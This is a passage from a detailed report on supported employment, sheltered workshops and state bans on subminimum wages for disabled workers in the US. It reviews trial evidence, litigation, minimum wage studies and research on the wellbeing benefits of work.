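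The firm can gain even though she is slower than the assistants whose scanning she takes over. She needs 12.5 hours to do ten hours of their scanning, which costs $187.50 in wages and frees $240 worth of their time. The firm would break even if she worked at 62.5 percent of their speed. This assumes that the assistants have equally valuable work to do in the ten hours they gain.

Prior's move from mowing lawns to a dry cleaner's showed how much a better job match can matter. Louis, a Rhode Island man, did rote tasks in a workshop for less than the minimum wage, then got a full-time job at a state hospital, where he uses his computer skills and love of mathematics to produce spreadsheets. His story comes from a Justice Department press release, *Department of Justice Reaches Landmark Americans with Disabilities Act Settlement Agreement*, which naturally features successes, but it still shows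 that a workshop could employ someone for manual work and never discover what else he could do.

Carving has drawbacks for the worker. The woman's job pays much less per hour than an assistant's, provides only 12.5 hours of work a week and offers no obvious route to promotion. Because it depends on one narrow task, she would be out of work if clients began sending their papers electronically.

### The trials in severe mental illness

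The strongest evidence on supported employment concerns people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia. The version for this group, Individual Placement and Support (IPS), accepts anyone who wants to work, starts the job search quickly, follows the person's preferences and places the employment specialist in the mental health team. It also provides benefits advice, and support with no fixed end date.

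De Winter, Couwenbergh and colleagues (2022), in *Who benefits from individual placement and support*, combined 32 randomised trials with 7,665 participants. In the 31 trials that reported employment rates, 48.8 percent of people offered individual placement and support (IPS) worked in an ordinary job during the study, compared with 28.3 percent of the control groups, who received other job services or their usual care. IPS helped people with every diagnosis the researchers examined, but it worked best for those with severe mental illness and milder symptoms.

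The difference means about one in five participants worked because of IPS. More than half of those who found work would probably have found it anyway, the same deadweight problem that wage subsidies have. If IPS cost $5,000 per participant, each additional person in work would cost $5,000 ÷ 0.205, or about $24,400.

The count of people who worked also includes anyone employed for a single day. Burns, Catty and colleagues (2007) measured hours as well in *The effectiveness of supported employment for people with severe mental illness*, a trial of 312 people in six European cities. Over 18 months, 55 percent of the IPS group worked for at least a day, against 28 percent of people sent to conventional vocational services, which mostly trained them first. Averaged over everyone in each group, IPS clients worked about 430 hours and the others about 120. That is a large relative gain, but 430 hours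 is only five and a half hours a week, or about ten among those who found work.

Earnings also rise, though often from almost nothing. *Supported employment* (Frederick and VanderWeele, 2019) pooled the trials that measured income and found a gain of roughly half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect. People may still not be able to live on their wages. *Assisting Social Security Disability Insurance Beneficiaries* (Drake, Frey and colleagues, 2013) reports on one of the largest trials, which offered IPS, together with better health care and insurance, to about half of more than 2,000 Americans on Disability Insurance. Of those offered this help, 60 percent worked within two years, compared with 40 percent of the control group, but hardly any left the benefit rolls as a result.

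In a more recent Danish trial of 720 people, 59 percent of the IPS group entered work or education within 18 months, against 47 percent of those who received the usual services (Christensen, Wallstrøm and colleagues, 2019, *JAMA Psychiatry*). The gap is smaller than in the older European trial, perhaps because Denmark's usual services were already good. De Winter and colleagues also found weaker effects in Europe than elsewhere, and suggested that generous benefits leave people with less to gain from a job.

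Some trials also show IPS clients working longer hours. *Impact of employment and income support interventions*, a review of help for young adults, describes a 2020 trial in which IPS clients were far more likely than others to be working at least 20 hours a week after a year. But the trial was so small that their true odds could have been anywhere from about twice to 42 times as high.

### Thinner evidence for intellectual disability

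Most workers under 14(c) certificates have an intellectual or developmental disability, and researchers have run far fewer trials with them than with people with severe mental illness. IPS Works, an organisation that promotes Individual Placement and Support (IPS), counts 43 randomised trials of the method published by 2025 in its presentation *Research on the Effectiveness of IPS* (2026), and 23 of them involved people with severe mental illness. *Employment Sustainability for People with Intellectual Disability* (Taubner, Tideman and Staland Nyman, 2021) reviewed research on whether people with intellectual disabilities keep their jobs and found only ten articles from the previous decade that met its criteria.

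The best experiment on supported employment dates from the mid-1980s, when the Social Security Administration ran the Transitional Employment Training Demonstration for adults with intellectual disabilities who received SSI. The agency offered about half of the 745 volunteers, chosen at random, a placement in an ordinary job, up to a year of on-site training, and help arranging later support. Decker and Thornton (1995) reported in *The Long-Term Effects of Transitional Employment Services* that over six years, the people offered these services earned about 70 percent more than the control group, while their SSI payments fell only slightly.

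That is good evidence that coaching can have lasting effects for some people with intellectual disabilities. The agencies placed about two-thirds of the treatment group in jobs, but only about a third of the group settled into lasting ones. Only about one in twenty of the people invited volunteered, and those who did were probably more eager to work and may have had more family support than the rest. The result therefore cannot be used to predict what would happen if a state closed its workshops and had to find jobs for everyone in them.

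*Individual Placement and Support and Participatory Workplace Intervention on the Work Participation*, a newer trial of 120 people with various work disabilities, had less encouraging results. People given IPS took an average of 352 days to start lasting paid work, compared with 394 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They started some kind of activity sooner, but this included education and trial placements as well as paid jobs. The trial may have been too small to detect a worthwhile effect.

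### What the cost comparisons leave out

Cimera also compared the costs of the two systems in *The cost-trends of supported versus sheltered employment* (2008). He found that each client's services, from entry to exit, cost an average of $6,618 in supported employment and $19,388 in workshops. Costs in supported employment fell over time as coaches withdrew, while workshop costs did not. In a 2012 review, he concluded that disabled people were financially better off working in the community than in workshops, whatever their disability.

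The cost comparison is biased if agencies send the people who need the least help to ordinary jobs. Someone who needs a supervisor nearby all day would be expensive to support anywhere, and is more likely to be in a workshop. Supporting that person might cost more after a move to an ordinary job. Comparing people with the same diagnosis only partly solves this, because two people with intellectual disabilities can need very different amounts of help.

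Adding up costs from entry to exit also makes short stays look cheap. A client who loses a job after three months and drops out costs the programme very little, even though the placement was not a success. A workshop place may also cover 25 or 30 hours of care a week, while a coached job may cover only ten. If a parent has to stay at home for the other hours, or Medicaid pays for a day programme, the saving from supported employment shrinks or disappears.

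Cimera's figures support the claim that supported employment is cheaper for the people who now use it, but they do not show how much a state would save by moving everyone else into it. A fair comparison would involve randomly offering ordinary jobs to people already in workshops and counting all their services, benefits and family care.

### The right to an integrated service

Evidence alone moved few people out of workshops. Lawyers pushed states to act by arguing that unnecessary segregation was discrimination. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers public services, and a Justice Department regulation under Title II requires states to provide those services in "the most integrated setting appropriate" to a person's needs. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled for two women whom Georgia had kept in a psychiatric facility after professionals thought they could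 live in the community.

Workers in Oregon applied the argument to employment in January 2012, when they filed a class action alleging that the state paid for their places in workshops although they wanted ordinary jobs. The federal government joined them the next year. According to the Justice Department, it was the first lawsuit to challenge a state's reliance on segregated employment. A settlement in effect from 2015 required Oregon to help 1,115 workshop workers into ordinary jobs and provide supported employment services to at least 7,000 people, including more than 4,900 school leavers. In August 2022, a court found that the state had fulfilled the terms.

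In Rhode Island, federal investigators began with a Providence school and an adult workshop that took many of its students. The students sorted jewellery for little or no pay. The adults earned an average of $1.57 an hour, and some had been there for up to 30 years, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Rhode Island and City of Providence*. A wider investigation led to a ten-year court-approved agreement in 2014 that covered about 3,250 people across the state.

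The agreement required the state to find people individual jobs at or above the minimum wage, averaging at least 20 hours a week across the group. Even a successful placement would not fill the hours that a workshop had covered, so the state also had to offer activities for the rest of the week in ordinary libraries, sports centres and other community places. It also had to move money from segregated services to integrated ones.

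Rhode Island missed every deadline in the first year. In 2016 the judge threatened fines of $5,000 a day for each breach, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Rhode Island*. Placements from workshops then met their target but fell short again in 2017, and in 2021 the Justice Department asked the court to hold the state in contempt. The judge later praised a large increase in funding but reminded the state of a deadline that had slipped to 2026, as Olmstead Disability News' *Judge Hails RI DD Progress But Calls For Critical Fixes* reports. A court can order a state to pay for coaches and plans, but placements also depend on employers such as restaurants, which it cannot order to hire anyone.

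### The federal government changes sides

The federal government has since rejected the legal basis for its Rhode Island case. On 18 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published *Application of the Rehabilitation Act and Americans with Disabilities Act*, which concludes that neither law requires states to treat "mentally disabled individuals" in integrated settings. The opinion reads *Olmstead* narrowly. Five justices in that case agreed that unjustified isolation is discrimination, but only four endorsed a test for when a state must offer a place in the community.

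The opinion concerns psychiatric and institutional care, not workshops. But if Title II does not require integrated treatment, it is hard to see how it could require integrated job services. The Justice Department went further in July, announcing in *Clarification on Department of Justice Guidance* (Federal Register, 2026) that it would no longer rely on its 2011 *Olmstead* guidance when enforcing the law.

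Several states were meanwhile suing to overturn integration rules under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. The federal government stopped defending the rules and joined the states in asking the judge to end the case. Their *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgement* (2026) cited the June opinion. The judge struck down the rules in late September.

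NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) stresses that the ruling left the Americans with Disabilities Act's protections and decades of case law in place. The National Council on Severe Autism's *Statement on DOJ Clarification Regarding Olmstead Guidance* (2026) also notes that *Olmstead* remains binding. In DREDF's *Community Living Is a Civil Right* (2026), two disability rights organisations explain which rights remain, because they fear alarming headlines will make people think they have none.

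Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue without the government, as workers did when they started the Oregon case, but a case like Rhode Island's, which federal lawyers investigated and filed, now looks unlikely. Bruce Darling, who heads the Center for Disability Rights, told NPR that disabled people have a right to integration "on paper" but that enforcement is a serious question. States also face pressure to cut Medicaid, and a state that wants to save money on job coaches has less reason to fear a federal lawsuit.

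### Section 511 and the choice to start in a workshop

The integration cases targeted states, whereas section 511 of the Rehabilitation Act, added in 2014, applies to employers. Employers cannot pay subminimum wages to anyone aged 24 or younger until that person has completed the required steps towards ordinary work. The law also bars schools from contracting with employers to put pupils to work at subminimum wages. Congress wanted young people to try for an ordinary job before a workshop became the default.

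Senator Cotton's bill would exempt adults from the preparatory steps and relax the continuing duty to counsel workers of all ages. An employer could instead show that it had tried to arrange the counselling and that the state agency had failed to provide it. Walsh reported in July that the bill had no cosponsors, though a companion bill was pending in the House.

Jennifer Lewis, who runs the Texarkana workshop that supports the bill, argues that the bill "expands options rather than limiting them". Her organisation also places people in ordinary jobs, and recently helped one client move to a job at a car wash after three years. She says some families prefer a structured setting partly because a disabled person who earns and saves too much can lose Medicaid services. Raising the asset limit would address that obstacle without lowering anyone's wage.

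Her complaint about delay is stronger. A school leaver who waits months for a state agency to complete the steps has neither an ordinary job nor a workshop place. But so few workshop employees leave for ordinary jobs that a first placement in a workshop can easily become permanent. Faster services would address both concerns, but the bill would remove the requirement without adding money to speed them up.

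### What the employer has to gain

Without a wage subsidy, an employer gains from hiring someone only if the person's net output is higher than the ordinary wage. Coaching does not reduce net output here because someone else pays for it. In the accounting firm, the woman's work saves $240 a week and costs $187.50 in wages, a gain of $52.50. If the firm had to pay for three hours of coaching a week at $30 an hour, it would lose $37.50 a week by employing her. Public money can cover that loss indefinitely, with the firm still paying her wage.

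Even with good coaching, supported employment depends on employers' demand for workers. Burns and colleagues found that local unemployment explained much of the difference in how well IPS worked across the six cities they studied. A specialist can persuade a firm to consider someone it would have overlooked, or find a task that suits them, but can help less where employers easily fill every vacancy.

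Now suppose software can do the firm's scanning for $40 a week. At $15 an hour, $40 pays for two hours and 40 minutes of work, so the woman would have to scan almost four times as fast as the assistants to be worth hiring. Coaching could not make her that fast, even if AI made the coaching free. Her employment specialist would have to find another task that a person can do more cheaply than a machine.

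## What happened when subminimum wages were ended

When a state bans subminimum wages, employers that hold certificates have to pay workers the full minimum wage or let them go. They can sometimes find tasks at which a person produces more, or get someone else to fund the difference. Campaigners and economists have long disagreed about which outcome would be most common.

### Two predictions

Defenders of subminimum wage certificates predict that jobs will disappear without them. If a worker's net output is worth $3 an hour, paying the federal minimum of $7.25 leaves a shortfall of $4.25 an hour, and the job ends unless somebody covers it.

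Opponents of the subminimum wage predict that ordinary jobs will replace the lost ones, because they blame low pay on segregation and employers' power more than on the workers' abilities. *The Transition to Competitive Integrated Employment* (2025), a report from the think tank New America, argues that the subminimum wage keeps workers from moving into ordinary jobs. An employer that can hire people for $3 an hour has little reason to train them, adapt their workstations or help them leave.

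A wage floor can even create jobs if workers have few employers to choose from. Suppose a workshop pays ten people $4 an hour, and each brings in $8 an hour after other costs. To attract an eleventh, it would have to offer $4.50 and raise everyone else's pay to match. The new worker would add $9.50 an hour to the wage bill ($4.50, plus 50 cents for each of the other ten) and bring in only $8, so the workshop does not hire. If the law requires it to pay everyone $7.25, an eleventh worker adds only $7.25 to the wage bill and still brings in $8, so the workshop gains by hiring.

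Both predictions can come true, for different people. The workers in the second example gain from a minimum wage of $7.25 because their net output is higher than that, while the worker in the first example may lose their job. A workshop that loses money even before paying wages may survive a ban if its grant funders will pay more, or close if they won't.

Workers also have to find the new job worth taking. Yin, Seo and Vu (2026), in *The labor market effects of subminimum wage elimination*, model this choice as depending on the wage, the benefits a person would lose, and the effort and expense of finding and keeping the job. Higher pay makes work more attractive, but someone on SSI keeps only about half of each extra dollar and may face a longer search or a harder commute. In theory, banning subminimum wages could therefore raise or lower disabled people's employment.

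### How the bans worked

By January 2025, 16 states had passed laws to end subminimum wage certificates, according to GAO. Disability Scoop's *These Places Banned Subminimum Wage. Here’s What Happened to Workers with Disabilities* (2026) reports 17.

Some bans took effect almost at once. Alaska's began on the day the state announced it in February 2018, and New Hampshire's began 60 days after the law passed in 2015. Employers could generally keep using existing certificates until they expired, typically within two years. Other states gave longer notice. California stopped new certificates in 2022 and ended the rest in January 2025, while Virginia has given employers until July 2030. In Washington the ban took effect in July 2021, but the last certificate did not expire until 28 February 2025, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries.

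Yin and colleagues obtained the federal certificate records for 2015 to 2024 through a freedom of information request and compared states with and without bans. By the second year after a ban, states had on average about 2,000 fewer certificate workers and 14 fewer employers with certificates than they would have had without it. In states that had completed their phase-out by 2024, certificate employment dropped to zero.

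The direction of this effect is unsurprising, but its size is uncertain. The estimate uses the raw number of workers in each state. When the researchers measured certificate workers as a share of the population, the states that later passed bans already had a different trend from the others. They suspect that states passed bans when their workshops were already in decline.

### Disabled people's employment after a ban

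Yin and colleagues examined whether disabled people in general lost work, using 2009 to 2024 data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Their sample was people aged 16 to 64 who reported a disability.

When they pooled all the years after a ban, they estimated that disabled people's employment rate had risen by 6 percentage points. The year-by-year estimates were too noisy to distinguish from zero, so they concluded only that they had found no evidence of a fall. They also found no detectable change in hours or hourly wages. In the pooled estimates, annual wage income rose by about 20 percent and welfare income fell by about 12 percent.

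Moving certificate workers into ordinary jobs cannot explain a six-point rise in employment, because the survey would normally have counted them as employed while they were in workshops. States that passed bans may also have been improving services for disabled people more widely, or the estimate may be due to chance. The income figures raise similar doubts because they are averages for all disabled people, most of whom never held a certificate job.

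The researchers could not tell from the survey whether people worked alongside colleagues without disabilities. They classified a job as competitive integrated employment if it paid at least the minimum wage or came with a pension, insurance or paid leave. A job in a segregated workplace could meet that definition.

Michelle Yin, who led the study, told Disability Scoop that the feared collapse in employment had not happened in any of the 15 states it covered. But in California, Colorado, Nevada and Virginia, existing certificate holders could still pay subminimum wages when the data ended. The evidence on bans in full effect therefore comes from at most 11 states, and several of those bans were only a year or two old.

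*Repeal of Subminimum Wages and Social Determinants of Health* (Kakara, Bair and Venkataramani, 2024) studied people aged 18 to 45 who reported serious difficulty remembering, concentrating or making decisions, a group that more closely resembles certificate workers. It used data from 2010 to 2019 from the American Community Survey, which covers about 1 percent of US households each year. The study examined New Hampshire, which passed its ban in 2015, and Maryland, which passed one in 2016. For each, it combined other states into a comparison group with the same employment trend before the ban, then measured how far the two diverged afterwards.

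New Hampshire's employment rate rose by 7 percentage points relative to its comparison group. Nobody in the state was working under a certificate when the ban passed, so the ban could not have caused the rise by moving people from certificate jobs into ordinary ones. The researchers note that New Hampshire spent more per person than Maryland on training people with intellectual and developmental disabilities for ordinary jobs. They also suggest that publicity about the ban may have encouraged families to look for work. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Venkataramani pointed to the symbolism of publicly valuing disabled workers.

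In Maryland the estimated rise was only 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from a 6-point fall to a 9-point rise. Employers there could use their existing certificates until October 2020, after the data ended, and 1,513 people still worked under them in April 2019. The study therefore covers one state with no certificate workers for the ban to affect and another where the ban was not yet complete. Both states had fewer than 2,000 certificate workers when their bans took full effect, so other states must account for much of the average fall that Yin and colleagues found.

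*Divergent Paths* (Clemens, Gentry and Meer, 2025) cites a doctoral dissertation that used the same survey for 2012 to 2019 and found a less encouraging result. A direct comparison of states with and without bans showed no effect on employment. But under the bans, employment among people with severe cognitive disabilities fell by about 5 percentage points relative to people without such disabilities. Hourly wages were about a third higher among those still working. Some of them may have got raises, but average pay also rises when the lowest-paid people stop working.

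### A small group in a large average

All these studies measure employment in a large group of people, few of whom ever worked under a certificate. The direct effect of a ban on the group's employment rate is:

fall in employment rate = share of the group holding certificates × share of those workers who end up without a job

Kakara and colleagues' Maryland sample for 2010 to 2014 included 3,448 people with cognitive disabilities, or about 690 a year. Because the survey covers about 1 percent of households, that implies roughly 69,000 in the state. Even if all 1,513 certificate workers were in the right age range, they made up only 2.2 percent of the group. If all of them had lost their jobs and found no other work, the group's employment rate would have fallen by 2.2 percentage points.

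A similar calculation is possible for an average state. *Effects of the Minimum Wage on Employment of Young Adults* (Chiswick, Corman and colleagues, 2025) counts about 6.5 million Americans aged 21 to 49 with cognitive disabilities, or about 130,000 per state. The table uses the 2,000 certificate workers per state from Yin and colleagues' estimate.

| Certificate workers who end up without a job | Fall in employment rate, Maryland | Fall in employment rate, average state |
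|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Half | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| All | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |

The margin of error in Maryland was about 7.5 points either way, so a ban's effect could have been detected only if it destroyed more than three times as many jobs as there were certificate workers. Yin and colleagues' pooled estimate has a margin of about 5 points either way. Their survey included people with every kind of disability, so the fall they were looking for was even smaller than the table shows.

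A study could therefore find no significant change whether every certificate worker found an ordinary job or none did.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the large effects, both good and bad. If only about 2 percent of a group work in certificate jobs, ending those jobs cannot directly lower the group's employment rate by 5 points. The dissertation's result could be a direct effect only if certificate workers made up a much larger share of its sample. Employment gains of 6 or 7 points would have to come mostly from people who had been out of work, such as those whose families heard about the ban and started looking for jobs.

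### Certificates disappeared without bans too

The number of certificate workers fell by more than half between 2010 and 2019, according to GAO. By 2019, only Vermont, New Hampshire and Alaska had bans in full effect. Yin and colleagues show that the number fell from 201,906 in 2015 to 40,579 in 2024, and that it also fell in states that never changed their laws. If bans reduced the number by 2,000 in each of 11 states, they account for 22,000 of that drop of 161,000, or about one in seven. Lawsuits against segregated services and federal limits on hiring young people at subminimum wages may explain some of the rest.

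Anyone who compares a state's figures before and after a ban will therefore credit the ban with a decline that was already under way. Comparing states with and without bans avoids this mistake, but the states without bans were losing certificate jobs too. If most people who left those jobs ended up without work, employment would have fallen in both groups of states, and the comparison would cancel out much of the loss. A finding of no difference can show at most that bans did no more harm to employment than the decline elsewhere did.

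During the decline, agencies may have first moved the people who were easiest to place in ordinary jobs. If so, the workers who remain when a ban takes effect need more help than those who left earlier, whose outcomes are too optimistic a guide to how the rest will do.

Yin and colleagues found that the share of disabled workers who reported earning less than the minimum wage stayed fairly stable over the decade, even as certificates declined. About 5 percent of the disabled workers in their wage data reported such pay (3,026 of roughly 59,000), and banning certificates would not help most of them. Yin and colleagues suggest that this group includes people on tips or piece rates, people whose employers break the law, and some who misreported their pay.

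### When the minimum wage rises for everyone

Ordinary minimum wage increases affect many more disabled people than bans on subminimum wages do, so their effects are easier to detect. These increases also test the claim that a higher wage floor causes the least productive workers to lose their jobs.

Clemens, Gentry and Meer studied states that raised their minimum wage by at least $2.50 between 2013 and 2018. They compared employment in 2011–2013 with employment in 2019, using states without new increases as a benchmark. The American Community Survey does not record how severe most people's disabilities are, but it includes official disability ratings for veterans. The researchers worked out which characteristics and types of impairment predicted a high rating among veterans, and used these to identify other people likely to have a severe disability. Everyone they classified this way had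 a cognitive disability, and 95 percent had difficulty living independently, so many probably resembled certificate workers.

After large minimum wage increases, employment among people with severe disabilities fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to people without disabilities. For those aged 22 to 54, it fell by 3.2 points. People with milder disabilities did about as well as people with none, and small increases had no clear effect on any disabled group.

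A loss of 2.1 points means that about one in six of the group's jobs disappeared, because only 13.2 percent of the group worked, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The working paper puts the loss at 6 percent of the group's employment, but that calculation mistakenly uses the employment rate of people with milder disabilities. Neither the 2.1-point nor the 3.2-point estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard, and the method for identifying severe disability assumes that impairments limit civilians in much the same way as veterans.

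Chiswick, Corman and colleagues used 2008 to 2023 data from the same survey to study people aged 21 to 49 with cognitive disabilities. They found that raising the minimum wage by $1 reduced employment in this group by 2.5 to 5.1 percent. They measured wages in early-1980s prices, so their $1 is roughly $3 today. A $1 increase in today's money would therefore reduce the group's employment by about 1 to 2 percent.

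The losses were greatest among people without a college degree, and they seemed to grow over several years. People with physical disabilities did not lose a significant number of jobs. Some people with cognitive disabilities stopped looking for work, perhaps because suitable jobs were harder to find or because they feared losing benefits. The study could not separate these explanations, so employers may not be responsible for all of the losses.

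Chiswick and colleagues found somewhat larger job losses after minimum wage increases in states where employers used certificates more, although the difference could be due to chance. If certificates had protected jobs, the losses should have been smaller in those states. Certificates were also still legal in the states with large increases that Clemens and colleagues studied. The option to pay less did not prevent the job losses, probably because few ordinary employers used it.

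These findings contrast with the small, uncertain effects that Kim and colleagues found at AbilityOne nonprofits, which have guaranteed sales and exist largely to employ disabled people. Workshops share that purpose, so they may try harder than ordinary firms to keep people on after a ban. But a ban raises wages much more than the increases in that study did. Going from $3.50 to $7.25 an hour, for example, more than doubles a worker's pay.

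### Tracking workers in Colorado and Oregon

Finding out what happened to certificate workers requires tracking them individually. GAO found two states with several years of usable records and published its findings in April 2025. The data covered people who had worked under certificates in Oregon between July 2014 and April 2024, and in Colorado between July 2021 and February 2024.

Of the roughly 1,000 people the states could track, between 39 and 46 percent had found jobs at or above the minimum wage, according to GAO's *Some States are Eliminating Subminimum Wages for People with Disabilities* (2025). The rest were not working but received Medicaid services, such as classes in social and daily living skills. The states could not trace about 1,000 other people, who no longer used Medicaid services. A summary on GAO's website says the states tracked about 2,000 people, apparently because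 it adds the two groups.

Those missing from the records may have found jobs, retired, lost their Medicaid eligibility or died. The share of all former certificate workers who had jobs was therefore somewhere between a low of 20 to 23 percent, if none of the missing people were working, and a high of 70 to 73 percent, if all of them were.

Even the lower figure is well above the 5 percent of workshop employees who left for a job in the community in 2000, though the 5 percent covers only a single year. The results for people the states could track are similar to those after the Remploy closures, when a quarter to a half of the workers found jobs, and to those for the last Dutch waiting list, where 39 percent found jobs.

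Neither state's records isolate the effect of a ban. Oregon's records begin five years before it passed its ban, and for most of that decade a court settlement required the state to help workshop employees into ordinary jobs. Its results may therefore be better than those of a state that bans subminimum wages and does little else. Colorado's records end more than a year before its ban took full effect, so they omit the last people to leave. With no comparison group, the records also can't show how many people would have stopped working anyway.

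GAO also interviewed 19 former certificate workers and their caregivers. They described more good experiences than bad in both certificate and ordinary jobs. One man had enjoyed woodwork, and a caregiver said workshop tasks had strengthened a man's weak left hand. Another caregiver said the workshops had offered nothing meaningful because the person was capable of more.

Some people in ordinary jobs had been promoted or had gained more control over their money. Others had struggled to find a job that was near accessible transport or that their caregivers considered safe. People who had moved to Medicaid programmes enjoyed outings to films and sports events but had lost their wages. GAO chose these people to represent a range of experiences, so the interviews cannot show how common each experience was.

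### Vermont

Vermont ended subminimum wages long before any other state, without a law banning them. It closed the Brandon Training School, a state institution for people with intellectual disabilities, in 1993. A 1996 law gave priority to individual services in the community. The state stopped funding new sheltered workshops in 2000 and closed the last one in 2002, after working with the University of Vermont to move people into ordinary jobs.

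Vermont spent years building an alternative to sheltered workshops before it removed the last workshop places. Both studies of state bans left Vermont out because its workshops closed before their data began. Yin and colleagues also thought its approach was too different from later bans to be comparable. Vermont shows that a state can operate without workshops or subminimum wage certificates, but it is weak evidence of what would happen in a state that banned subminimum wages without building an alternative.

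### The least productive workers

None of these studies measured workers' productivity and then followed them through a ban, but they suggest that a ban helps some certificate workers into better-paid jobs and leaves many of the least productive without work. A substantial minority of the workers Colorado and Oregon could track got ordinary jobs, so their low pay had not reflected a fixed limit on what they could do. Most of the others were not working, even though Oregon had spent years helping people move into such jobs. Large minimum wage increases also seem to have reduced employment more among people with severe disabilities than among other people of the same age.

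Yin and colleagues looked separately at people with several disabilities and people who had not finished high school, and found no consistent fall in employment after a ban. However, employment in these groups was already following a different trend in the states that passed bans than in other states, so the comparison is unreliable. Yin told Disability Scoop that people with the most significant disabilities may stop working, and that former certificate workers were more likely to find new jobs in states that had invested in coaching and supported employment. The second claim is plausible, but her study could not link certificate workers to the survey, so it did not directly observe whether they moved to new jobs.

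Coaching or a better-matched job may raise some people's output enough to cover the minimum wage. For the rest, someone has to pay the difference, and a ban does not specify who. Yin and colleagues recommend combining bans with job coaching, transport and wage subsidies like Sweden's.

Hugo Dwyer heads VOR, an organisation that wants to keep subminimum wage certificates. He told Disability Scoop that workshops suit people who can do more than a day programme requires but whom even a patient employer would struggle to accommodate. If a state closes the workshops and does not subsidise jobs, these people are likely to end up in unpaid day programmes.

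## What work gave people besides pay

When a job costs more than its output is worth, the case for funding it depends on what else it provides. It might give the worker daily structure, company, status, skills and a sense of being useful, and give their family a break from caring for them. Some of these benefits may be available without a job. If a choir or a day centre provides them equally well, a government could fund that instead and pay the person an income separately.

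Much of the research goes back to Marienthal, an Austrian factory town whose main employer closed during the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda, who studied the town's unemployed with colleagues in the early 1930s, later argued that people work for money but also get five things they did not set out to get: structured time, social contact, status, regular activity and a share in a common purpose. Another researcher, Fryer, replied that unemployed people suffer mainly because a lack of money stops them from planning their lives.

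Both theories were probably partly right. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers of evidence on people without jobs, describes an Australian study that compared them. Money troubles were the best predictor of unemployed people's wellbeing. Status, structured time and common purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. A survey like this cannot establish causes, because people who are already depressed may find it harder to get work.

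### Paid work, unpaid work and cash in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of work from those of income. It involved 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where refugees have no legal right to work. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to an eight-week job recording what their neighbours were doing. They worked two and a half hours a day, about three days a week, and earned about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. Others received 450 taka a week just for answering a short survey, and a control group received 50 taka for the same survey.

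The job raised scores by 0.21 units on an index of seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth. Cash raised them by 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People with the job were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. They also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, although the researchers had designed the job to need no mathematics.

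When the eight weeks ended, the researchers offered the workers one more week at various wages. About 70 percent were willing to work for nothing. About 55 percent turned down 200 taka for answering a survey, roughly the average participant's savings, so that they could work unpaid instead. (The abstract says 66 percent, which does not match the detailed results.)

The researchers also tried to find out which part of the job improved wellbeing. Giving randomly chosen workers a calendar of their working days in advance made no difference. Workers had few extra conversations, and most of those were on their days off. People who had been the most idle did not gain more than others. The clearest difference was in how people ranked their own value to their family. Men with the job ranked themselves higher than the control group did, while men who received only cash ranked themselves lower.

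In *The Household at Work* (2024), Hsu, Hussam and colleagues then added an unpaid version of the job in a six-week experiment with 2,513 married couples. They offered one spouse in each couple the paid job, the unpaid job or cash, and surveyed both spouses. The table shows the change in wellbeing compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

| Offer | Men who got it | Their wives | Women who got it | Their husbands |
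|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid job | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Cash | 0.02 | 0.09 | about 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Unpaid job | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

Unpaid work barely helped the people who did it. The paid job may have helped more than cash and unpaid work combined, but the researchers could not rule out that its effect was just the sum of the two. The comparison for women is especially uncertain. IGC's *Impact of employment on wellbeing*, a summary of the same experiment, puts their gain from work at four times their gain from cash, instead of twice, and notes that the difference is not statistically significant.

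Wives benefited almost as much when their husbands received cash as when the men got the paid job. Wives of men with the job were also 31 percent less likely to report physical threats from them, and violence fell by similar amounts when husbands received cash or unpaid work.

These experiments show that a job can improve people's lives in ways that the same money does not. But the participants had fled mass killings, had almost nothing else to do and lived in a community that expects men to earn. The jobs were also short and part-time, so the gains might fade if people did the same work for years.

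### The job guarantee in Marienthal

Ninety years after the original study, Austria's employment service tested the reverse of what had happened in Marienthal. From October 2020 to March 2024, it guaranteed a job to anyone unemployed for at least nine months who lived in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the programme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

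Participants first had about eight weeks of training, then took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or worked for a new social enterprise, which renovated furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. They earned at least the minimum set by collective agreements, about €1,500 a month. The programme adapted jobs to people's health and other commitments, and about 30 percent of the first participants had a recorded disability or medical condition. Nobody had to accept a job, but everyone who was offered one after the training took it.

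Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months before the other. They then compared the early starters with those still waiting. The table shows the early starters' gains on a questionnaire based on Jahoda's theory, with each answer converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benefit | Gain in points | Probability of a gain this large by chance |
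|---|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 19.9 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 13.8 | 2.9% |
| Activity | 11.1 | 5.7% |
| Social contact | 8.5 | 12.3% |
| Common purpose | 6.3 | 15.7% |
| Structured time | 5.0 | 17.3% |

Early starters were employed for only about half of the extra time they could have worked, so the gains from having a job may be about twice as large as those measured. Participants' general wellbeing also improved, but there was no clear effect on anxiety, depression or physical health.

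The largest improvement was a reduction in financial strain, as Fryer would have predicted. Early starters had an average monthly income of €1,280, compared with €888 for those still waiting. Because the experiment had no group that received only the extra money, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from working. It also relied on survey answers from just 43 people. Those still waiting knew that a job was coming, which may have raised their spirits and hidden some of the benefit. A comparison with unemployed people in similar towns found larger gains in wellbeing and status, although only about a third of the people approached there answered the survey.

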